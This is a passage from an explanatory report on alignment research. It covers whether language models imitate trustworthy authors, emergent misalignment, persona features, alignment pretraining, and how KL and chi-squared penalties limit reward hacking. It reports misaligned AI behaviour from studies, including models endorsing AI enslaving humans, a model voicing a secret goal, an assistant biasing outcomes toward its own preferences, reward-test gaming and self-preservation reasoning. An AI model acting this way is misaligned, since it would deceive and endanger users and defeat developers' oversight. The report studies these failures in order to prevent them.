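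There is more tension over self-preservation. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI determined to preserve itself might find it rational to eliminate humanity so that nobody could switch it off, and that imitation could produce this determination. Cohen and Hutter would call such a system a terrible imitation of a person. Their argument holds if the imitator's desire to survive stays as limited as a person's, but Bengio and colleagues worry more about what even an ordinary desire to survive would lead to in a system with superhuman abilities.

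## Whose behaviour a language model predicts

Imitation and KL penalties toward an imitator both depend on the assumption that the reference model predicts people whom developers trust. This assumption combines three claims: the model is a predictor, the authors it predicts are human, and those humans behave well in the situation at hand. Any of these can fail while the others hold. For example, even a perfect predictor might be predicting a machine or a con artist.

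### Prompts as evidence

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Evan Hubinger and four co-authors suppose that pretraining has produced a pure predictor and ask what could still go wrong. They compare a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The language model's "camera" is the process that turns events into training text, from people writing web pages to developers collecting and filtering them. To predict that text well, the model must infer something about the world that produced it, including who is writing and why.

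A prompt works as evidence about the world, because the model continues it as if the same words had turned up in its training data. Developers can convey that something is true only by supplying text that would be likely if it were true.

Hubinger and colleagues gave a GPT-3.5 model the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model generated text saying that there is no single solution, as most real articles with that heading would. When they changed the heading to present the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the output claimed a full solution and outlined it, because the model was now predicting a different kind of document. A reader can't tell from the text whether the outline was the model's best attempt at a solution or just what such a report would claim.

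So a developer who wants excellent work from a predictor has to supply evidence that someone excellent wrote it.

### When an AI is the likeliest author

In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from exceptional human players, but by 2022, a strong enough game must have come from a computer. Hubinger and colleagues expect the same change in other fields. As AI systems improve, better work becomes stronger evidence of an AI author. As they write more of the web, any given page also becomes more likely to be written by AI.

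Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. In an invented example, a predictor initially gives a document a 98% chance of having a human author, a 1.8% chance of having a harmless AI author and a 0.2% chance of having a hostile AI author. The prompt then implies a certain quality of work.

| Work the prompt implies | Chance that a human's text fits | Chance that an AI's text fits | AI author | Hostile AI author |
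|---|---|---|---|---|
| A competent summary | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 2% | 0.2% |
| A publishable new result | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 17% | 1.7% |
| Decades of progress in one paper | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 99.5% | 10% |

For the publishable result, the AI authors contribute 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 and the humans 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.00098, so the AI share is 0.0002/0.00118, or 17%. The table assumes that hostile and harmless AIs are equally likely to write each text. If hostile ones were ten times more likely to publish the revolutionary paper, because it gave them a way to manipulate its readers, their share in the last row would be just over half.

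A predictor can imitate a hostile AI even if no such AI exists and the predictor itself isn't superintelligent. It only needs to represent the possibility that such systems exist and would try to deceive people. Hubinger and colleagues compare the predictor to a human researcher who does their best to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write. It would be unwise to take that researcher's advice, even though they are only human.

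Their direct evidence is slight. A GPT-3.5 model wrote an article about the future of AI and ended it with a line crediting an AI writer. When they prompted for the author's name near the start of the article instead, the model generated "Sophia". OpenAI had already trained this model as an assistant, which might have made it more likely to mention AI.

The argument is sound for an ideal predictor, but the danger depends on what share of AI authors are hostile. If nearly all the AI-written text a predictor has seen came from well-behaved chatbots, that share could be far below a tenth, and predicting an AI author would usually be harmless.

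### Keeping the predicted author human

Hubinger and colleagues go through eight remedies and find a limit to each.

| Remedy | Limit they give |
|---|---|
| Accept only proofs that a computer can check | Few useful outputs take this form, and the checker may have flaws |
| Describe a world where AI development has stalled | A hostile AI might already exist and have faked the evidence |
| Train only on old text, or ask about the past | Old text is scarcer, and a past that contradicts the training data looks like fiction or manipulation |
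| Describe a world whose AIs are safe | Developers need a good idea of how to build a safe AI |
| Ask the model which prompts are safe | Developers must already trust the author of the answer |
| Split the work into many short predictions | Each extra prediction can add risk, and feeding results into later prompts makes them look less human |
| Remove AI-written text from the training data | Any text that slips through weakens the lesson, and a hostile AI could get people to write for it |
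| Ask only for work that people could do | Developers give up anything beyond human ability |

The second remedy covers some grim scenarios, such as a nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough safety researchers alive to continue their work. It is limited because prompts contain only evidence. This example, again with invented numbers, uses a prompt for a solution to the alignment problem within a year. The second column adds news reports that a disaster has destroyed the world's chip factories, an event with a probability of 1 in 100.

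| Explanation of the prompt | Probability without the disaster | Probability with the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| People solved the problem | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| A new hostile AI wrote a false solution | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| A hostile AI already existed and faked everything | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Share of hostile authors | 50% | 50% |

The disaster all but rules out a new AI, but it also makes the human explanation a hundred times less likely. It doesn't change the probability of an existing AI that can fake news reports, so that AI then accounts for the whole hostile share. If the probability that such an AI already exists were 1 in 10 million instead, the disaster would cut the hostile share to about 1%. The remedy therefore works only while the model assigns a very low probability to a hostile AI already existing, and developers may not know what probability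 it assigns.

Splitting a task across many predictions keeps each request modest. But if each prediction independently has a 1% chance of a hostile author, a hundred predictions have a 63% chance of including at least one. The risk grows more slowly if the model's predictions already reflect whether hostile AIs are likely, because they then tend to be all safe or all unsafe.

Hubinger and colleagues conclude that careful prompting might safely extract work as good as the best conceivable human groups could produce, but no better. They also advise against asking for more than the model can do, because this doesn't improve the work and makes the model more likely to predict an AI author.

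### How a reward changes the author

A KL penalty doesn't avoid this problem, because a reward also acts as evidence. Suppose the reference model is a mixture of possible authors, with weight w_a on author a:

ρ(y) = Σ w_a · ρ_a(y)

The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies ρ(y) by exp(r(y)/λ), so each author's new weight is

w_a′ ∝ w_a · E_a[exp(r/λ)]

where E_a averages over that author's texts. Training shifts probability towards better texts and also towards authors who tend to write them.

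If human authors have a weight of 99% and always earn a reward of 1, while AI authors have a weight of 1% and always earn 3, the AI authors' weight rises to 7% at λ = 1, 36% at λ = 0.5 and 97% at λ = 0.25. Switching entirely to an author with weight w_a uses at most ln(1/w_a) nats of KL, or 4.6 nats for the AI authors. A budget of 10 nats is therefore enough to switch entirely to any author with a weight of at least 1 in 22,000.

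In this example, the KL limit keeps the policy close to the reference model, as intended. But the reference model also predicts the behaviour of authors whom nobody meant to trust.

Real networks don't store a weighted list of authors. Whether training shifts them between something like authors is an empirical question, and the most striking evidence comes from an experiment on computer code.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

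Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. Its answers included malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) later published a longer account in *Nature*, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. Their training set contained 6,000 coding tasks, each answered only with flawed code. After training on it, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of ordinary questions, compared with 0% before. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

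Comparisons with other models help to explain why. Models trained on secure code didn't become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests. In a third comparison, the user had asked for the same insecure code, for instance to teach a class about security, so writing it no longer implied bad intent. Models trained on that data didn't become broadly misaligned either.

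A predictor that infers what sort of author it is imitating would behave this way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model initially assigns odds of 10,000 to 1 that the author is a careful programmer rather than a malicious one, and that the careful programmer leaves a security hole in 2% of programs and the malicious one in 80%. Each flawed program multiplies the odds of malice by 40, so after three of them the odds favour malice. If the user asked for the hole, both programmers would supply it, so the odds would hardly change.

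An incompetent programmer might leave as many security holes as a malicious one. If so, no number of flawed programs would show which kind of programmer wrote them, and the weight the model gave to each would depend on how common each was in its pretraining data. That may be one reason most of GPT-4o's answers stayed normal.

Betley and colleagues also trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen model that had only been pretrained. It answered every question with code, so they placed the questions inside the source code of a web application. This model also became misaligned, at a higher rate than the version already trained as an assistant. Emergent misalignment therefore doesn't depend on training a model to be an assistant first.

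### Assistants as characters

In *The Persona Selection Model*, the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this explanation into a general account of chatbot behaviour. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then explain most of the chatbot's behaviour. On their account, one can predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer.

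Some of their evidence is hard to explain in any other way. When they started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal and let the model finish the sentence, it wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Paperclips are a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and Anthropic's training is very unlikely to have rewarded any interest in them. Claude has also referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar.

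Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to look for such characters inside the networks. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activity into features that people can often interpret. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that strongly affects emergent misalignment. In the pretraining data, this feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

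Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four openly available models. Training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made between 17% and 35% of the models' answers misaligned. They then strengthened one feature at a time in models trained on good advice. Strengthening a feature associated with attempts to turn an assistant "evil" made 62% of a model's answers misaligned, while strengthening features chosen at random had almost no effect.

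Of a million web documents run through the models, stories about villains and domination activated the harmful features most. These documents stood in for the models' real training data, which are secret. This association doesn't prove that such stories created the features.

Training directly on the villain stories did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a language model wrote from them did. Either the question-and-answer format or something in machine-written prose explains the difference, but the experiment doesn't fully separate them. Vetter and colleagues say that language models wrote every data set known to cause emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues mention an exception, in which incorrect answers written by people also caused broad misalignment, though the resulting models were often incoherent.

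A stronger test is to change what the bad behaviour implies about character. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had become broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on tasks. When the researchers first trained the models on documents that broke the association between cheating and bad character, the broad misalignment disappeared. This is good evidence that how a model generalises from cheating depends on the kind of character it associates with cheating.

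### What the character account leaves unexplained

Harmful training may do more than select a bad character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that it also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and coherent. A model damaged in this way has become worse at prediction, instead of predicting a worse person equally well. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) adds that the account of Marks and colleagues doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether it explains everything the model does.

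The role of pretraining is also less clear than the villain stories suggest. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal response to a question before narrow training partly predicted how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. That fits the idea of an existing disposition. But *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes an artificial world in which researchers controlled all the pretraining data. The share of misaligned examples in that data had little effect on how broadly misalignment spread from easy tasks, but it mattered more for harder ones. If real models work the same way, some broad misbehaviour can arise without many misaligned examples in pretraining.

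The most practical test is whether anyone can predict such failures before training. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) presents more than 5,000 questions about 17 models and 32 data sets. Leading models did poorly when asked directly for forecasts. A more elaborate method did well above chance, but not yet reliably enough to guide the choice of training data. One can often explain a surprising result by asking what sort of character would write something, but this doesn't yet give developers dependable warnings.

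### Learning from stories about AI

The character a chatbot plays is usually an AI, so the model has to predict how an AI would behave as well as draw on what it has learned about people. Most of its training text on AI behaviour is human speculation.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested how much this reading matters. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each and varied only the material about AI. One model got ordinary web text, and another got the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For two others, they added machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other) in high-stakes situations.

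They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of questions, each a choice between a safe action and a misaligned one. The added documents covered situations similar to those in the first group of questions, but none of those in the second.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
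| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The stories of good AIs had a large effect that carried over to new situations. The evidence that training a model on text about bad AIs makes it misaligned is weaker. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so a rise from 45% to 51% could mean that its choices became more random rather than more misaligned. The rise also didn't carry over to new situations. Removing discussion of AI helped in both groups, which is better evidence that ordinary web text does some harm.

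Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training as assistants. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on text about good AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. The model pretrained with extra stories about bad AIs also behaved better than the one pretrained on ordinary text. In some other versions, where the stories about bad AIs came late in pretraining, their harmful effect persisted.

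The experiment tested small models on multiple-choice questions, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run per data set. The good stories also did not protect against emergent misalignment. The experiment still shows that a model's predictions about AI can change a great deal while its training text about people stays the same.

This matters for the claim that the predicted people are trustworthy. Even if every author in the training data were honest and kind, many would still have written about AIs that lie and seize power. *Alignment midtraining for animals* recounts Hubinger's warning that the problem could become far worse once models class themselves with superhuman AIs, which people portray much more darkly in writing than they do chatbots.

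Human character may also be the wrong standard for an AI. Marks and colleagues list traits that would suit an AI but rarely appear in people or fiction, such as being comfortable with being switched off or working alongside many copies of oneself. They suggest writing stories about AIs with these traits and adding them to the training data. This would partly address Bengio's worry about inherited self-preservation, but it means deliberately training the model to follow an example no human has set.

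### Whether a trained assistant still predicts

A base model, which has only been pretrained, is the clearest case of a predictor. Developers often train it further before using it as a reference model. One view, which Marks and colleagues think is roughly right but too strong, is that this training only updates the model's beliefs about what it is predicting, as a long prompt would.

An assistant still behaves much like a base model outside a conversation, which supports this view. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat markers, it treated the request as text inside a data file and completed the file.

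But they also found behaviour that doesn't fit prediction. They wrote a message in which the user promises to flip a coin. If it lands heads, Claude will have to work out a dice probability, and if tails, write a program for poisoning a city's water. The message breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. They repeated the test with 50 combinations of tasks, including ones where tails led to the task Claude prefers. The trained model consistently favoured the outcome Claude would like, while the base model typically gave each side about 50%.

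A good predictor of coin flips would not favour heads. The Assistant's preferences seem to have influenced text that someone else was supposed to be writing. This is a problem for a safety argument that treats the reference model's probabilities as estimates of how often trusted people would do something, because after assistant training those probabilities can also reflect what the Assistant would prefer.

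Marks and colleagues also cite studies that found new features in trained assistants, though in one study these made up less than 1% of the total. They describe how training could produce deception without creating a dishonest character. If developers train a model to answer well but deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to play someone who lies about them. Or, whenever the Olympics come up, it might learn to switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. That character would be telling the truth, so a search for dishonest characters would miss the deception.

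More reinforcement learning could take models further from prediction. AlphaZero's chess shows that rewards can create goal-directed behaviour that isn't copied from anyone. Marks and colleagues say their account didn't seem to get worse during 2025, when developers greatly expanded this kind of training, but they call this an intuition and think the account could become much less useful. A commenter on *the persona selection model*, the LessWrong version of the post, raised the case where reinforcement learning uses more compute than pretraining, and pointed to a forecast in which reinforcement learning gradually distorts the existing character instead of replacing it.

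### Reference models today

The reference model that Ouyang and colleagues used in 2022 had a fairly clear demonstrator, their group of contractors. Current reference models can differ from it in the text they were trained on and in how developers have already trained them.

Some of the text now comes from AI systems. Marks and colleagues report that information in the pretraining data about earlier chatbots appears to influence the characters that current assistants play. Their company has also trained models on purpose-written descriptions of AIs behaving admirably. Six other language models wrote the documents that changed the behaviour of Tice and colleagues' models so much. Whoever writes a small part of the data can therefore strongly influence what a model predicts, at least on the subject they write about.

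Machine-written text can also pass on traits that nobody intended to teach. Betley and colleagues told a language model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers. When they removed the instruction and trained GPT-4o on the numbers alone, GPT-4o became misaligned, most strongly on questions formatted like the number tasks. A reader might have noticed something odd in the data, because some of the numbers, such as 666, had obvious associations. Vetter and colleagues cite other work in which traits spread through data that looked entirely unrelated.

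Text written by chatbots is harder to remove than text about AI. Tice and colleagues' filter flagged about 9% of pretraining documents because of the words they contained. A recipe or news report written by a chatbot would pass through the filter unless it mentioned AI.

Earlier reinforcement learning weakens the link to human behaviour in a different way, because a KL penalty measures only the latest departure. Suppose that a dangerous action has a probability of one in a million under a model of human text. A first round of training makes it 1,000 times as likely, and it reaches 0.1%. Developers then use the result as the reference model for a second round, which multiplies its odds by another 1,000 and brings it to about 50%. If nothing else changes, the divergences are

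first round, from the human model: 0.006 nats

second round, from the first: 2.8 nats

second round, from the human model: 6.2 nats

Neither round looks extreme, and the two figures add up to less than half of the total departure from the human model. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping the original reference model and measuring every later policy against it. They may not want to, since the original is less useful and a penalty toward it would undo some of the earlier training.

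A recent reference model therefore imitates people only in part. Its knowledge and most of its habits still come from human writing, but other AI systems may have written some of its training examples, and its designers may have chosen parts of its character. It can still be a good reference model if developers have tested its behaviour thoroughly. They then trust it because of those tests, rather than because a person would have behaved the same way. The tests cover common situations much better than rare ones.

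## Which reward errors a KL penalty can contain

Even when developers are right to trust their reference model ρ, their reward is only a proxy, so a policy trained on it can learn to exploit its errors. A KL penalty can limit the damage from some of these errors but not others, depending on how rare the largest errors are and whether they tend to occur on bad outputs.

### Large errors that are not rare enough

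*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as the true utility V plus an error X, and asks how quickly large values become rare among outputs sampled from ρ. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than exp(−at) for every positive a. For example, a distribution whose chance of exceeding t falls as 1/t² is heavy-tailed, while the exponential and normal distributions are light-tailed.

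Their Theorem 1 states that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution with as high a mean as we like and as small a KL divergence from the first as we like. The proof moves a little probability far out into the tail. Moving probability p to an event that has probability s under ρ adds about p · ln(p/s) nats of KL divergence when p is small and s is much smaller than p.

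Take a reward whose chance of exceeding t is 1/t². It exceeds a million once in a trillion outputs. A policy that produces such outputs 0.1% of the time, and otherwise copies ρ, has a divergence of

0.001 · ln(0.001/10⁻¹²) ≈ 0.02 nats

and its expected reward rises by at least 1,000. Going out to a billion, the policy needs only one such output in a million for the same gain, and the divergence falls to about 0.00003 nats.

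If the chance of exceeding t is exp(−t) instead, moving 0.1% of probability beyond a million takes about 1,000 nats. Any policy that gains 1,000 points needs at least 993 nats.

Theorem 3 extends the result to language models. It assumes that each action just adds a token and that the reward depends only on the finished text, as in ordinary chatbot training. The proof raises the probability of every text with a reward above t by the same factor, then derives the next-token probabilities that produce this distribution.

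In this case, no policy is optimal under a KL penalty. A heavy tail makes Z, the average of exp(r/λ) under ρ, infinite for every penalty strength λ, so for any policy, another has a higher penalised score.

### What happens to true utility

By Theorem 2, a limit on KL divergence from ρ limits how far the average of a light-tailed quantity can move, and the average returns to its value under ρ as the divergence goes to zero. For example, if true utility is normally distributed under ρ, a policy within 0.02 nats of ρ can raise its average by at most 0.2 standard deviations.

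When the true utility is light-tailed but errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, there are sequences of policies whose proxy reward goes to infinity and whose KL divergence from ρ goes to zero, while their true utility approaches a value no higher than ρ's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

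The name slightly overstates the result. A policy that copies ρ 99.9% of the time is mostly as safe as ρ, and training has only raised its proxy score without making it more useful. The outcome is much worse if the other 0.1% of outputs can do enormous harm. The losses are then heavy-tailed too, so Theorem 2 no longer applies, and a KL divergence of 0.02 nats could allow true utility to fall by as much as the proxy rises.

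The theorem also doesn't show that training will find these policies. With a fixed penalty, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence both keep growing, which could still let utility rise. They worry more about holding the divergence near a chosen value, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some runs. This leaves a limited number of nats to divide between better answers and occasional outputs with absurdly high scores. Once those scores are high enough, reward increases more if answer quality slips and the nats saved go toward even more extreme outputs.

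### Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality

Theorem 4 covers the favourable case, in which true utility under the optimal policy grows without limit as λ goes to zero. This holds if utility and error are both light-tailed, utility has no upper limit, and the proxy reward has a continuous distribution. Error and utility must also be independent, a condition that appears in the paper's discussion but not in the theorem's statement.

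Independence allows a short argument. The optimal policy multiplies each output's probability by

exp((V + X)/λ) = exp(V/λ) · exp(X/λ)

When V and X are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V, so the policy favours high utility exactly as much as it would with a perfect reward and the same λ.

Most of the KL divergence still goes into increasing the error. Suppose utility and error are both normal with mean zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 respectively. At λ = 0.5, the optimal policy has a divergence of 10 nats and a proxy reward of 10, of which 2 points are real utility and 8 are error. With a perfect reward, the same divergence would give 4.5 points of utility. More training always increases utility in this case, but inefficiently.

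This argument works only if an optimum exists for small λ, so the tails must be somewhat lighter than the theorem's wording suggests. If the tail probability is exp(−t), for example, Z is infinite for every λ ≤ 1, so no optimum exists.

Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for an agent that samples from ρ and keeps only outputs scoring above a threshold, much as a quantilizer does. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², and utility is normal with a standard deviation of 1. An error above 1,000 occurs once in a million outputs, while a utility above 10 occurs about once in 10²³. An output that scores over 1,000 is therefore almost certainly an ordinary answer with a huge error, and raising the threshold brings average utility back to its value under ρ. If the error is independent of utility and its tail falls faster than any exponential, raising the threshold increases utility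 without limit.

### Errors that depend on quality

Real reward models probably violate the independence condition, and seemingly reasonable substitutes for it don't work. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, utility is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is zero for outputs with a utility above 1 or below −1, and for those in between it is normal with a standard deviation of 2. The error is light-tailed, and it averages zero at every level of utility. Yet a score of 10 is far more likely to come from a mediocre output with a lucky error than from an excellent one. As the threshold rises, average utility never gets past 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the selected outputs in fact crowd towards the top of the mediocre range.)

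The same thing can happen with a reward that has no tail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program gets a reward of 1 if it passes its tests and 0 otherwise. Under ρ, one program in a million solves the problem, and one in 10,000 passes by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers. Because both kinds get the same reward, the optimal policy multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the cheating programs remain 100 times as common as the real solutions for any value of λ. Loosening the penalty produces more passing programs, but about 99% of them still pass by recognising the tests.

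Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why other researchers have seen true quality fall under strong optimisation, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appear light-tailed.

### Measuring the tails of reward models

Two openly available reward models were tested, one built on Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. Both scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random strings and Starling's scores on Llama's texts were roughly normally distributed. The distribution of Starling's scores on random strings was ambiguous, but those strings poorly represent what a trained language model writes.

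A sample of 16,000 contains little evidence about the rarer outputs that a 10-nat budget would let a policy exploit. A further test therefore searched directly for high-scoring strings, using a method designed to find prompts that defeat safety training. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and had a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰ under Llama. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge by 13.35 nats and gain about 0.02 points of reward, whereas catastrophic Goodhart requires a large gain in reward from a small divergence.

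This is decent evidence that these two reward models don't have the problem, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and the tests measured reward rather than error. The evidence doesn't apply to other kinds of reward. For example, an agent that trades shares would naturally receive its profit as the reward, and financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed.

Developers can remove a heavy tail by clipping the reward. Researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely limit each change in score to between −1 and 1. Clipping works well when the extreme values are mistakes, but it adds a new error when they are real. A trading agent with clipped profits, for example, gets the same reward whether it loses a thousand dollars or a billion.

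### What other distances forbid

Changing the distance is another option. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, an online post, considers a whole family of distances that contains KL divergence. The Rényi divergence of order a is

D_a(π||ρ) = ln( E_π[ (π/ρ)^(a−1) ] ) / (a − 1)

As a approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order a between the policy π and the reference model ρ becomes the KL divergence. As a grows to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio π/ρ. An agent that maximises its score minus this divergence is a quantilizer at infinite order. At order zero it is nearly a pure maximiser, because a policy that takes the best action 99% of the time and copies ρ otherwise has a divergence of zero.

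The table lists several measures of distance from ρ for two policies. The first policy moves 0.1% of its outputs to an event with a probability of one in a trillion under ρ, as in the example above. The second makes an ordinary improvement by always choosing from the better half of ρ's outputs. The last column gives the reward errors whose average stays bounded whenever the distance is bounded.

| Distance | Rare exploit | Ordinary improvement | Errors it can contain |
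|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.001 | 0.5 | Those with a fixed maximum |
| Rényi, order ½ | 0.001 | 0.69 | Those with a fixed maximum |
| KL (order 1) | 0.02 | 0.69 | Those whose large values are exponentially rare |
| Rényi, order 2 | 13.8 | 0.69 | Those with a finite variance |
| Chi-squared | 1,000,000 | 1 | Those with a finite variance |
| Largest log ratio (infinite order) | 20.7 | 0.69 | Those with a finite average |

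KL divergence rates the exploit as a much smaller departure than the improvement. From order 2 upwards the ranking is reversed.

The post suggests estimating the divergence from samples, using the largest ratio in the sample for the infinite-order divergence. This can miss the outputs that matter, because a batch of 100 samples from the policy would contain no example of the 0.1% exploit about nine times in ten.

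Total variation distance does worst because it measures only how much probability moves, regardless of where it goes. Suppose the careful bookkeeper never deletes the ledger, but deleting it earns the most reward. A policy within a total variation distance of 0.01 can then delete the ledger 1% of the time, which any finite KL limit would rule out.

Theorem 2 of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* shows that, under a total variation limit, the best policy raises the probability of an action only if that action is optimal for the reward. This holds even when the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted policy. Moving probability to a good, ordinary action uses up the same amount of the limit as moving it to the best one, so the policy gains nothing by favouring the ordinary action. If developers fear reward-optimal behaviour, optimising under this limit makes only that behaviour more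 likely.

### Chi-squared penalties

The chi-squared divergence is the average of π/ρ over outputs from π, minus 1. It has a direct connection with reward error. Write e(y) for the error on output y. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[|e|] = E_ρ[ (π/ρ) · |e| ] ≤ √( E_π[π/ρ] · E_ρ[e²] )

If the squared error averages 0.01 over ρ's outputs, the average error is at most 0.2 for a policy whose average ratio is 4, and at most 1 for one whose average ratio is 100. So errors measured on the reference can help developers bound a new policy's average error.

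In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) use this to study rewards learned from a limited number of human comparisons. They combine chi-squared and KL penalties. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy makes no output more than about 1 + 1/λ times as likely as it is under ρ. At λ = 0.1 that limit is 11, compared with about 22,000 for a KL penalty alone.

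One of their examples has four kinds of answer. The numbers below come from their formulas with n = 1,000, where n sets how rare the unusual answers are.

| Answer | Probability under ρ | True reward | Learned reward | KL, λ = 0.05 | KL, λ = 0.145 | Combined, λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4% | 94% | 99.4% |
| Rare and excellent | 0.05% | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
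| Rare and bad | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 96% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Useless | 49.9% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 3% | 0.03% |

The learned reward does not distinguish the two rare answers because neither appeared in the comparisons. With a weak KL penalty, the policy learns to give the bad one. A stronger penalty prevents this but leaves more probability on useless answers, and a strength of 0.145 is about the best compromise. The combined penalty can be weak enough for the policy to drop the useless answers without relying on the reward for answers missing from the comparisons.

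Their main theorem guarantees that, with the right λ, the learned policy does nearly as well as any policy whose outputs the comparisons cover adequately. It holds if the reward is bounded and people's choices follow the logistic model described at the start of this report. If preferences can be circular, so that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no algorithm can offer the same guarantee. The theorem covers only errors caused by too little data. If all the raters prefer flattery, the reward model will learn to reward it, and collecting more comparisons won't correct this.

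Huang and colleagues tested the idea on a one-billion-parameter model that summarises online posts. They changed one line of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4o to judge the summaries against a baseline.

| λ | Passes through the data | Win rate, combined penalty | Win rate, ordinary DPO |
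|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting, in the first row, the difference is within the margin of error. The new penalty mainly makes bad settings much less harmful. This is partly because it is stronger than the old one at the same λ, so each row compares penalties of different strengths. It still helps developers who can't measure true quality well enough to tune λ.

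### Penalising the states a policy reaches

A reward can also be wrong however much data developers have. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of c in the situations the reference policy visits. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for how short journey times are while cars drive normally. But a policy that maximises average speed parks cars on the slip roads, which keeps motorway traffic fast and leaves the drivers behind the parked cars waiting indefinitely.

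Measure each gain over the reference in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/c) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − c²) · χ²) )

where χ² compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. Unlike Kwa and colleagues' favourable theorem, this one needs no independence. It does need a finite variance, and a tail of 1/t² is just too heavy for that.

The guarantee covers only mild optimisation. Suppose the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8 and proxy rewards are normally distributed. Choosing from the top half of outcomes by proxy reward raises the proxy by 0.80 standard deviations with χ² = 1, which guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25. Choosing from the top tenth raises the proxy by 1.75, but χ² is then 9 and the guaranteed gain is slightly negative. With a correlation of 0.5, even choosing from the top half guarantees no gain. Laidlaw and colleagues also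 construct cases in which a better policy exists but the bound is never positive.

They also measure the distance between the states the policies visit instead of between the actions they choose. They prove that no penalty on the average divergence between action probabilities, for a very broad class of divergences, can guarantee an improvement in every environment. In a simulated insulin pump, the proxy reward counts the price of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference at each step looks close to it, yet the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Averaging over steps hides this drift, just as KL per token hides a departure that builds up over a long text.

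The two measurements are equivalent for a chatbot that answers one prompt, but they differ for agents that act over many steps. Each figure in the table is the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, states and actions | Chi-squared, states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
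| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
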